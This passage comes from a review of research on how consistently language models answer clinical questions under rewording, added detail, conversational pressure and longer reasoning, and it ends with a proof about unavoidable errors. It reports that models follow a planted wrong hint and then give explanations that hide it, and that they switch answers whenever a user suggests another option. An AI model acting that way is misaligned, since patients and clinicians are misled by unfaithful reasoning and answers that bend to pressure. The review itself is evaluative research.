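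| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 7% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 72% | 15% | 37% |

The most accurate model has the most fragile questions and the least accurate has the fewest, but this doesn't necessarily mean there is a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. The last column leaves out changes from one wrong letter to another, and a model that is wrong 71% of the time makes many of them. On DiagnosisQA, the biomedical model had the fewest fragile questions of all 16 models, at 18%.

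Some questions are also far more sensitive to rewording than others. If every rewording of every question had a one-in-ten chance of changing the answer, the share of changed answers would vary between questions with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Most of the measured standard deviations were around 20 points. One would expect this if rewording mainly changes answers when the model's top options are nearly tied.

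Answers changed most often when GPT-4o-mini had rephrased the question at the end of the case or translated clinical language into lay language. Expanding an abbreviation or turning an active sentence into a passive one changed them much less often. Extra training on medical text made no consistent difference. The models' confidence often stayed about the same when the answer changed, so it was of little use for spotting unstable answers.

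Part of this sensitivity came from compressing the models' parameters to 4 bits each, which the researchers did to save memory. When they reran Llama-3.1-8B on DiagnosisQA at 16 bits, the share of rewordings that changed its answer fell from 7% to 3%, and the share of fragile questions fell from 20% to 12%. Most other models changed less, and a few became more sensitive at 16 bits. Still, a hospital that compresses a model to run on a cheaper machine should test the compressed version.

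Larger models do better, though not uniformly. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested models that accept images as well as text. The models had to label chest X-rays, each with accompanying text, as normal or abnormal. The researchers put the task in four prompts that imitated different styles of clinical documentation, then measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

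κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P is the share of prompt pairs that lead to the same answer, and P_e is the share expected by chance. If a model labels half the X-rays abnormal, P_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.75 means that two prompts lead to the same answer for 87.5% of patients.

GPT-5 scored 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.76 in an experiment where text and image sometimes contradicted each other. On that assumption about chance, two documentation styles would give opposite labels for about one patient in eight. In a second experiment, which added irrelevant old reports to the record, the same models scored 0.95 and 0.96, or about one patient in fifty. The two experiments used different prompts, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Weaker models did badly in both. Janus-Pro, a small open model, scored 0.05 in the first, barely better than labelling the X-rays at random for each prompt.

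### How accuracy hides the changes

Ten lost answers and ten gained ones cancel out in an accuracy figure. For a model that is right on 80 of 100 cases both before and after rewording, the full count would be:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Wrong before** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model was right under both wordings for only 70 patients.

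If rewording turns b answers from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the number of correct answers falls by b − c, but at least b + c answers change, and more if some move from one wrong answer to another. A statistical test of accuracy detects the difference between b and c, not their sum. If accuracy stays at 80% across 100 patients, b and c are equal and can be as high as 20, so the answers for up to 40 patients could switch between right and wrong without changing the total. At 97% accuracy, the limit is six. High accuracy therefore limits this kind of harm, and the gap between the change in accuracy and the number of changed answers can be widest for mediocre models.

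*What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, the pathology study in which paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of answers without a detectable change in accuracy, also tested the sentence that introduces the question. SlideChat, the most stable of the four systems, changed a quarter of its answers when only this sentence varied. A hospital's software team might write such a sentence once and never review it. Keeping it fixed would remove this source of variation, but a largely accidental choice of wording would still affect which patients get which answers.

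### The order of facts and options

Doctors don't all write a patient's history in the same order. Alkaeed and colleagues cite work by Hager and colleagues on 2,400 hospital cases, in which reordering the information changed the models' performance by 5% to 18%. The models were variants of Llama 2, which is more than three years old, so these figures may not hold for current models.

More is known about the order of answer options, which matters less because real patients don't come with a list of options. Moving each option along by one place significantly lowered the accuracy of the two slide-reading assistants in the pathology study. Newer general models seem less affected by the position of the right answer in earlier examples. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three worked examples in which the right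 answer was always B, then a question with a different right answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

### Irrelevant detail and the patient's tone

Medical records contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the current decision. To test its effect, Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented but realistic old reports, such as those for a knee X-ray or a brain scan, to each chest X-ray case. With five reports added, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5, which has medical training. It fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. The extra reports changed fewer than 3% of the correct answers from each of these last two models, but as many as 21% of Janus-Pro's.

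A model can give the same diagnosis when a case is reworded but change it when extra details are added. Subedi (2025), in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, wrote 52 textbook-like cases, made four superficially different versions of each, and ran every version three times through the public websites of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models gave equivalent diagnoses every time. Subedi then added colourful but supposedly irrelevant details to ten of the cases. For example, one patient compared her pain to stepping on a Lego brick barefoot, and another collected vintage teacups. ChatGPT changed its diagnosis in three of the ten cases and Gemini in four.

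Ten cases are too few to compare the models, but both had always given the same answer when a case was repeated, so the added details are a more likely cause of the changed answers than chance. Some of the changes may not have been mistakes. One added detail was that a patient wore a woolly scarf indoors in mild weather, and feeling the cold is a classic symptom of an underactive thyroid, which was among the conditions in the test set.

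*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) is the study that most carefully separates the effect of wording from chance. The researchers altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect treatment, and asked four models, including GPT-4, to reply. Another model then used each reply to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a test. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed even without rewording. To account for this, the researchers resampled replies to the unaltered messages and subtracted that baseline. The table shows the remaining differences in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

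| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The figures for dramatic language are the largest and the least trustworthy. Llama-3-8B, a small model, wrote those versions and made the messages 10% to 15% longer, so it may have changed how ill the patients sounded. Simple text-editing rules added the typing errors and extra spaces. Those edits could not have changed how ill the patients sounded, so the 6-point increase in changed advice from extra spaces is hard to justify.

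Dramatic rewording also made the models wrongly tell patients to manage at home more often, by 5.9 points over the baseline, and most of the other alterations had smaller effects in the same direction. Overall accuracy did not change because, as in the arithmetic above, some answers improved while others got worse. But missing a cancer complication is a more serious error than recommending a needless appointment. Female patients fared worse than male patients on several of these measures.

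Gourabathina and colleagues then ran 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, partly as simulated conversations between patient and model, and found that the alterations cut diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. The loss was 7.5 points when the model only read the case and 7.6 in a conversation of several turns, which doesn't support their conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. Something else seems to have made these cases more sensitive to the alterations, perhaps that the model had to name a diagnosis instead of answering yes or no.

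### Pressure over several turns

Suggesting a different answer is the most effective way to change a model's answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line suggesting a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to each of 100 exam questions. ChatGPT-5 followed the wrong hint 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Without hints, the same models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases where it followed the hint, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a reader would see only a medical argument for the wrong answer.

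This test may overstate the danger, because a model has little reason to distrust an examiner's hint. A patient who asks "could it be Lyme disease?" makes a weaker claim, but may go on to ask about several other diseases. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, imitated this by spreading the options of a multiple-choice question over a conversation. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. Each later turn introduced another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. It passed only if it kept the right answer to the end.

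Small risks compound under this rule. A model with a 95% chance of keeping the right answer at each of four turns keeps it throughout only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Of the 17 models that Guo and colleagues tested, 14 did worse on MedQA in conversation than when they saw all the options together, and the average loss was 16 percentage points. On a harder set of published clinical cases, GPT-5.2 lost 2 points and Llama 3 70B lost 29. The models ran at temperatures of 0.7 or 1, which adds randomness to the answer at each turn, so some of the loss may come just from asking repeatedly.

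In a second version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model had to keep answering "none of the above", which they treat as a form of abstention. The average loss on MedQA doubled to 32 points. GPT-5.2, whose performance had been steady when the right diagnosis was an option, lost between 21 and 35 points depending on the question set.

A model should change its answer when someone suggests a better one. To test whether models do this selectively, Guo and colleagues took cases where a model had rejected a wrong answer in favour of "none of the above", then suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Models often switched at nearly the same rate for both kinds of suggestion, up to about half the time. Such a model switches because someone made a suggestion, largely regardless of what it was.

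### When the answer should change and doesn't

A model should have ignored all the changes described so far, but a short addition can also be the most important sentence in the record. "She started apixaban last week" is as short as a remark about vintage teacups, yet it could completely change the treatment of a head injury because apixaban makes bleeding more dangerous. A model that ignores both sentences will still do well on every test of rewording consistency.

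In the pathology study, SlideChat's accuracy hardly depended on the tissue slide. It answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it, and a slide from the wrong patient made no detectable difference either. The general language model underlying SlideChat got only 43.5% without slides, so SlideChat must have gained about 31 points by learning patterns in how such questions and answers go together. SlideChat was also the most stable of the four systems under rewording. Its low reliance on the slide may be part of the reason, since it removes one possible source of variation in the answers.

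Restrepo and colleagues found the same neglect in much stronger models. They replaced either the X-ray or the accompanying text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, and scored the answers against the original patient's diagnosis.

| Model | Nothing swapped | X-ray swapped | Text swapped | Text alone | X-ray alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
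| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Replacing a patient's text with someone else's reversed most of the answers, but replacing the X-ray hardly affected them. GPT-5 could extract some information from the image, since it scored 0.67 with the image alone, but it made almost no use of this information once it had text. Relying on the text is not unreasonable in itself, because the text predicted the diagnosis better than the models' own reading of the image did. A radiologist who noticed that the text and image contradicted each other would ask whether the files had been mixed up. The test allowed only "normal" or "abnormal" as answers, so it cannot show whether the models would have done the same.

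In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. Six models answered both versions with a chain of thought. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, both reasoning models, and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B. It fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, although the paper's text and table differ on which drop belongs to which model.

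Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that models that seem to reason are matching patterns. A milder explanation is that exam questions ask for the best option listed, so a model trained on thousands of them will have learned that one of the options is nearly always right. The habit would still be dangerous on a ward, where a doctor might ask whether a breathless patient has pneumonia or heart failure when the cause is a blood clot in the lung.

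Afolabi and colleagues deleted information instead. They had each model explain its answer to an exam question, then blanked out the details in the question that the explanation relied on, one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor could also manage without one of them.

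To generalise to a patient unlike any in its training, a model has to recognise which features of the description are only style and which make this patient different. Reducing its sensitivity to every change does not achieve that. Suppose the pneumonia patient's gap is again 0.41 in favour of admission. An irrelevant rewording lowers it by 0.5, while a normal repeat oxygen reading lowers it by 0.7. Both changes switch the recommendation to "discharge", but only the second should. If training halved the model's response to everything, the shifts would be 0.25 and 0.35, and the model would recommend admission in both cases. It would be more consistent, but it would no longer act on the new reading. Training is a clear improvement only if it shrinks the first shift and leaves the second alone, and a test containing only paraphrases cannot distinguish that from a general loss of sensitivity.

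Subedi's study included nine cases in which new clinical information should have changed the diagnosis. ChatGPT changed its diagnosis more often than Gemini (78% of cases against 56%), but physicians also judged more of its changes inappropriate (33% against 22%). Nine cases are little more than anecdotal evidence, but they illustrate that a model can be more responsive to new information without showing better judgement.

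### Close variants of easy questions

Most of the models above are at least a year old. For the newest ones, the best evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. A model therefore has to ignore changes that don't affect the right answer and respond to those that do, such as a change in the number of steaming mugs.

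On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also applied a version of pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed, to whole families, and the same models averaged 85.8% on that measure. The best, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored below 20%. The top five all scored 100% when one success per family was enough, so they could solve every kind of problem in the exam but did not always do so.

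These family scores are close to what independent errors would produce. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each of four answers right, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right 89% of the time. This suggests the top models' errors are spread across many families, with few in each, so they are hard to avoid by not using the models for a few types of case known to cause errors.

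The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. It may also understate how much trouble models would have with clinical cases, which can have several almost equally defensible answers, unlike a question about counting mugs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text, which is a bad sign for reading X-rays and tissue slides.

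## Whether longer reasoning and larger models are less consistent

A reasoning model may make thousands of random choices before it reaches its recommendation, while a model that answers in one token makes only one. The extra choices could make its recommendations vary more, but later steps in a chain of thought can also undo the effects of earlier ones. Only experiments can show whether they do so often enough to offset the added variation.

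### Why extra steps can push either way

In the earlier pneumonia example, a single comment on the oxygen reading settled the recommendation. A longer chain of thought has more points where this can happen. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of making an error at each step and never corrects one. After 50 steps, only 36% of runs would be free of errors (0.98⁵⁰). The others may have gone wrong at different steps and reached different answers.

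Suppose that a correct run has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and a wrong run has an 18% chance of recovering. As the chain gets longer, the share of runs that are wrong levels off at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18), or 10%. With these invented numbers, extra length does serious harm only if the model rarely corrects its own mistakes.

Runs can also reach the same answer by different reasoning. One may start from the oxygen reading and another from the patient's confusion, and both may end in "admit". This is likely when the patient is plainly ill, but when the findings conflict, the starting point may decide the answer.

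### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from variation between runs. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, but their method suits any task that a model can repeat. It splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

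Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. If each run is simply right or wrong, and p is the chance that it is right, the split is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

A stable error has p = 0, so it is all bias. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues calculate it for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use a related formula based on the probability given to each option, and they found similar patterns with other versions.

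Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. The table compares two invented models. Its last column shows the chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong, which is twice the variance.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Patients for whom two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% | 20 in 100 |
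| Stronger model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% | 12 in 100 |

Out of 100 patients, the weaker model might always be wrong on 20, right in half its runs on 40, and always right on the other 40. The stronger model might be right in 60% of its runs on 25 patients and always right on the other 75. The stronger model's error-incoherence is more than twice as high, but it changes its answer for fewer patients and makes a quarter as many mistakes.

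The measure gives even odder results on a single question with two possible answers. If a model is right in a fraction p of runs, its variance is p(1 − p) and its error is 1 − p, so variance divided by error is p. A model that is right in 99% of runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, although it almost never changes its answer. A doctor who wants to know how often a second run would give a different answer needs the variance itself.

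### Longer answers to the same question

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of them reasoning models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software. In most tests, they collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different groups of worked examples before each question and ran each version three times. The variance on these two sets therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as differences between repeated runs.

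When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length for every model and task. Total error also rose with length, with variance growing faster than bias, so the shrinking-error effect in the table above cannot explain the result.

Difficulty is a more likely explanation, since models reason longer about harder questions. *AdaThink-Med* (2025), which presents a method for shortening medical reasoning, also found that longer correct answers to medical questions came with more uncertainty. The method cut the average response of a Qwen3 model from 1,888 tokens to 954 while keeping accuracy competitive. Much of the original length therefore added little to accuracy.

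To hold difficulty constant, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. They found the same for software repairs when they split the runs by number of actions.

This is better evidence, but it still doesn't prove that length causes variation. A run may be long because the model made an early error and then needed more steps to work through the case. Similarly, longer operations have more complications partly because complications take time to treat.

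Deliberately changing the length of reasoning gives a different result. Users can set a reasoning budget, which roughly controls how much a model reasons before answering. Larger budgets improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If the total error and the share due to variance both fell, the variance must have fallen too. The budget's effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long runs.

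Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets help because they give models more chance to backtrack and correct themselves. They tested this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on the science questions, and on general knowledge, error-incoherence was higher when "Wait" appeared more often. "Wait" may mark confusion as often as correction, so this test doesn't settle whether their explanation is right.

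Averaging several runs reduced error-incoherence more predictably. Averaging o4-mini's probabilities over groups of runs reduced the variance in inverse proportion to group size and left the bias unchanged. For the stronger model in the table, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.006 and error-incoherence from 60% to 13%. The bias would stay at 0.04 because averaging does not remove stable errors.

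### Training models to reason for longer

A more direct test is to train otherwise similar models to reason at different lengths. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, using three small models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Within each comparison, they used the same training set-up but varied how strongly it penalised long answers. They then tested the trained models on mathematics and programming.

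Accuracy often rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On one mathematics competition, the best length-penalised version of the 4-billion-parameter model got 24.7% of the answers right using about 6,600 tokens each, while the version with no penalty got 19.5% right using more than 12,000.

However, the most common answer continued to improve. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that, in the longest-reasoning models, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but a larger share of runs gave a different answer.

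Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70 out of 100 problems, and 90% of runs on each problem give that answer. Running the model once per problem then gets about 63 right. If longer reasoning makes the most common answer right on 78 problems, but only 80% of runs give it, running the model once per problem gets about 62 right. These figures ignore the occasional run that is right when the most common answer is wrong. In this example, longer reasoning improves the most common answer but doesn't help someone who asks only once.

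In three of the four settings that the paper examines in most detail, answers varied most at the shortest and longest reasoning lengths and least in between. Very short reasoning ended before the model had settled on an answer, and very long reasoning led it away from a good one. In the fourth setting, variation rose steadily with length. The best length could differ for a much larger model or a clinical case, but these experiments are the clearest evidence that extra reasoning can itself increase variation.

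### Larger models and harder questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy.

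On the hardest questions, bias fell faster with model size than variance did. This matches the example of the two invented models above, where the stronger one makes fewer mistakes but a larger share of them vary between runs. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on general knowledge. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

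Lower error-incoherence on easy questions is only partly a benefit, because a larger share of the errors a large model still makes on them recur when the question is repeated, as the largest Llama model's errors did on the exam questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias again fell much faster than variance. The networks always chose the most likely token, and the variance came from starting at different points. The result therefore supports the idea that errors build up over many steps, but not the idea that a larger model gives different answers to an identical input.

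### Agents that fail every time

Rabanser and colleagues provide the main evidence that larger models are less consistent. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that remained after they excluded those with known errors.

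Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score combines consistency, resistance to rewording and technical faults, and how well an agent predicts its own success. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

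Such variety would lower their consistency score even if the result never changed. The score gives equal weight to whether the agent succeeds or fails consistently, whether it takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that solved every task in every run but scored 0.7 on each of the other two parts would get 0.8 overall. Patients care mainly about the treatment, although a hospital may care about the order of actions when it audits an agent.

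The part that measures success has a different problem. It uses the (2p−1)² score described earlier, which gives the maximum score to a model that always fails. The table uses 100 invented tasks to show how a poor small model can therefore score higher than a good large one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 0 | 60 |
| Tasks it solves in half of its runs | 20 | 30 |
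| Tasks it never solves | 80 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 10% | 75% |
| Consistency score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Score adjusted for accuracy | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The last row shows one minus the ratio of each model's average variance to the maximum possible at that model's accuracy. For accuracy a, this maximum is a(1 − a), which a model reaches when it has the same chance of success on every task. The adjustment reverses the order of the two models.

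An appendix to the paper describes the published score as adjusted in this way. But the formula always divides by 0.25, the maximum across all accuracies, so it doesn't separate consistency from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the effect on GAIA's harder tasks, where some models became more consistent, probably because they failed every time. To find out how much of the size effect has the same cause, researchers would need to compare large and small models at equal accuracy.

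Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy, and they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. The comparison slightly disadvantaged them, because only the other models ran at temperature zero. If long reasoning greatly increased variation, reasoning models should have done clearly worse under these conditions.

### Chain of thought on clinical text

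The largest clinical test of chain of thought measured performance but not repeatability. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks, such as extracting diagnoses, assigning codes and answering questions. The tasks were drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step first.

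Chain of thought lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, or 8% of its score, and weaker models generally lost more. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues rechecked four models with the prompts reworded in four ways, and the direction of the effect did not change.

The loss relative to direct answers on the same cases also grew with the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o, it rose from roughly 5% on the cases with the shortest reasoning to 15% on those with the longest. Losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the original text. A model whose reasoning departs from the record has more opportunities to introduce information that isn't in it.

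These results count against asking for a chain of thought when the task is to find a fact in a note. They are less informative about deciding whether to admit a patient, which requires weighing facts against each other. They also provide little evidence about reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but it is trained to reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks for it.

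Two smaller studies examined consistency more directly. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* compared five reasoning models with three other models on clinical multiple-choice questions. Developers had built three of the reasoning models from those other three, so the comparison held much else constant. Models, particularly smaller ones, answered inconsistently when the question format changed, and the paper concludes that reasoning can make matters worse unless this inconsistency is addressed first.

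In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models graded short clinical summaries five times. Claude gave the same grades in every run, while the small Mistral 7B was less stable. For Mistral Large, agreement between runs (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when the prompt included examples of graded summaries. Neither study supports the idea that small models are more consistent in clinical work.

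*LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, ran each model three times and found that accuracy varied slightly more between runs for reasoning models than for other models. The standard deviation for reasoning models was at most 0.45 percentage points. But most of the other models ran at temperature zero and the reasoning models did not, which could explain such a small difference. Accuracy can also stay the same between runs even when individual answers change.

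### Steady errors in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate systems are also safer. The researchers gave 34 models 200 written radiology questions and varied what the models could read before answering. A radiologist had marked each wrong option that could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement, and the researchers call choosing one of these a high-risk error.

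They also sampled answers repeatedly and scored their stability, with 100 meaning every sample chose the same option. The paper calls this score "confidence", but it measures repeatability. The table gives averages over the 34 models for four of the six conditions.

| What the model could read | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Stability when right | Stability in high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
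| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 94.9 | 87.8 |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 91.6 | 81.4 |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 96.8 | 93.0 |
| Explanation written by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 98.5 | 85.4 |

Filling the available space with retrieved text made answers less stable and barely improved accuracy. A report from a multi-step search, in which a model had already gathered and organised the evidence, improved accuracy and stability. Compared with a one-step search, the report raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but it also made dangerous mistakes more stable, and the share of answers that were highly stable but high-risk or unsafe rose from 5.7% to 8.0%.

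The gain in stability may be smaller in practice. Wind and colleagues prepared one search report for each question and gave it to every model in every run. An agent in actual use would search again each time and might find different evidence, so its answers could vary more.

*Safety and accuracy diverge* is also a stronger title than the table supports. High-risk errors fell sharply in the condition where accuracy rose most, although that condition is unrealistic because the radiologist wrote the explanation knowing the correct answer. The evidence for divergence comes mainly from the smaller differences between search methods. Classifying errors as high-risk is also partly subjective, since a second radiologist agreed with the first on only 60% of the options.

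More accurate models gave more stable answers even when they were wrong. Across models and conditions, each extra percentage point of accuracy went with a 0.4-point rise in the stability of incorrect answers. This seems to contradict the finding by Hägele and colleagues that larger models' errors become more incoherent on hard questions, but radiology questions may be hard in a different way. All 34 models got one radiology question wrong, and 33 of them chose an option marked as high-risk. An error shared by nearly every model is mostly bias rather than variance. Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples between runs, which would have added variance.

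Agreement between different models shows a similar pattern. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) reports that a multi-step search made models agree more often on the correct answer to 45 of 169 radiology questions and less often on 10. On a few of those 10, many models switched to a wrong answer together.

### The form of the trade-off that survives

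Better reasoning does not generally make models less consistent. Larger reasoning budgets usually reduced variation slightly, and reasoning models were about as consistent as others that ran at temperature zero. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer in all ten runs on at least half of the cases, even at temperature 1.

There is some evidence that on hard questions, as models get larger, errors that repeat from run to run tend to fall faster than errors that vary. A larger share of the remaining errors therefore varies, but a hospital that moved to a larger model wouldn't necessarily see answers change more often.

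Past some point, longer reasoning can make a model's most common answer more accurate while making its individual answers vary more. A hospital that runs the model once per patient gets a single answer, which may not be the most common one. However, the evidence for this trade-off comes from small models solving mathematics and programming problems. None of the clinical studies above varied the length of reasoning while repeating the same judgement calls, where near-ties are most common and the effect could be largest.

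## The proof that answering every wording forces errors

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that there are simple problems on which any program that always answers, whatever the phrasing, will be wrong infinitely often. They use "consistent reasoning" to mean handling a task however someone phrases it, whether as "Tell me the time!" or "What is the time?". The paradox is that some program gets all of these problems right if each has only one fixed phrasing.

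The proof covers every possible computer program, even one with unlimited memory and time. It therefore applies to language models and to whatever replaces them, but only for the kind of problem it describes.

### A dosing problem with an exact answer

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the paradox with chemotherapy. A patient needs a total dose of 1. One treatment delivers 1/10 per unit of time and another delivers 1/2. If x₁ and x₂ are the times spent on each, the task is to find the shortest schedule:

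minimise x₁ + x₂, where x₁/10 + x₂/2 = 1 and neither time is negative

The first treatment alone takes ten units of time and the second alone takes two. Any mixture takes longer than two, so the answer is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. For other rates, the program only has to find the treatment with the larger rate and give it all the time. If the rates are equal, every division of the time is equally good and counts as correct.

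The difficulty comes from the many ways to describe a number. One half can be written as "0.5" or as a short program that prints 0.5000 and keeps adding zeros forever. Bastounis and colleagues allow any description from which a computer can calculate the number to any desired precision. Two descriptions of the same rates are therefore two wordings of the same problem.

A few digits are enough to separate 1/10 from 1/2. But suppose the first rate is 1/2 and the second is equal or very close to it. The program calculates the second rate to three digits and gets 0.500, give or take one in the last place, and six digits give 0.500000. These results don't settle whether the rate is exactly 1/2, in which case any schedule is correct, or differs from 1/2 at the hundredth digit, in which case only one is. A program that must answer has to stop calculating at some point, and a later digit could still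 have shown that the rates differ.

### Why one wording is easy and all of them are not

When the first rate is 1/2 and the second can be any number that a computer can calculate, only one problem is a tie. If every problem has a single fixed wording, a program can answer every problem correctly. It stores the wording of the tie together with a correct schedule. For any other problem, it calculates digits until they show that the two rates differ, which must happen eventually.

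If wordings are unlimited, the tie has infinitely many descriptions, so the program cannot store them all. It could recognise some, such as "0.5" and "one half", by examining their text instead of just running them, but no program can recognise every description of one half. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and recognising every description of one half is impossible for the same reason.

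For any program that always answers, someone could write a wording that makes it fail. Call the program A, and let the description of the second rate consist of these instructions:

1. Run A on this very problem.
2. Until A answers, keep giving the rate as 1/2, to more and more digits.
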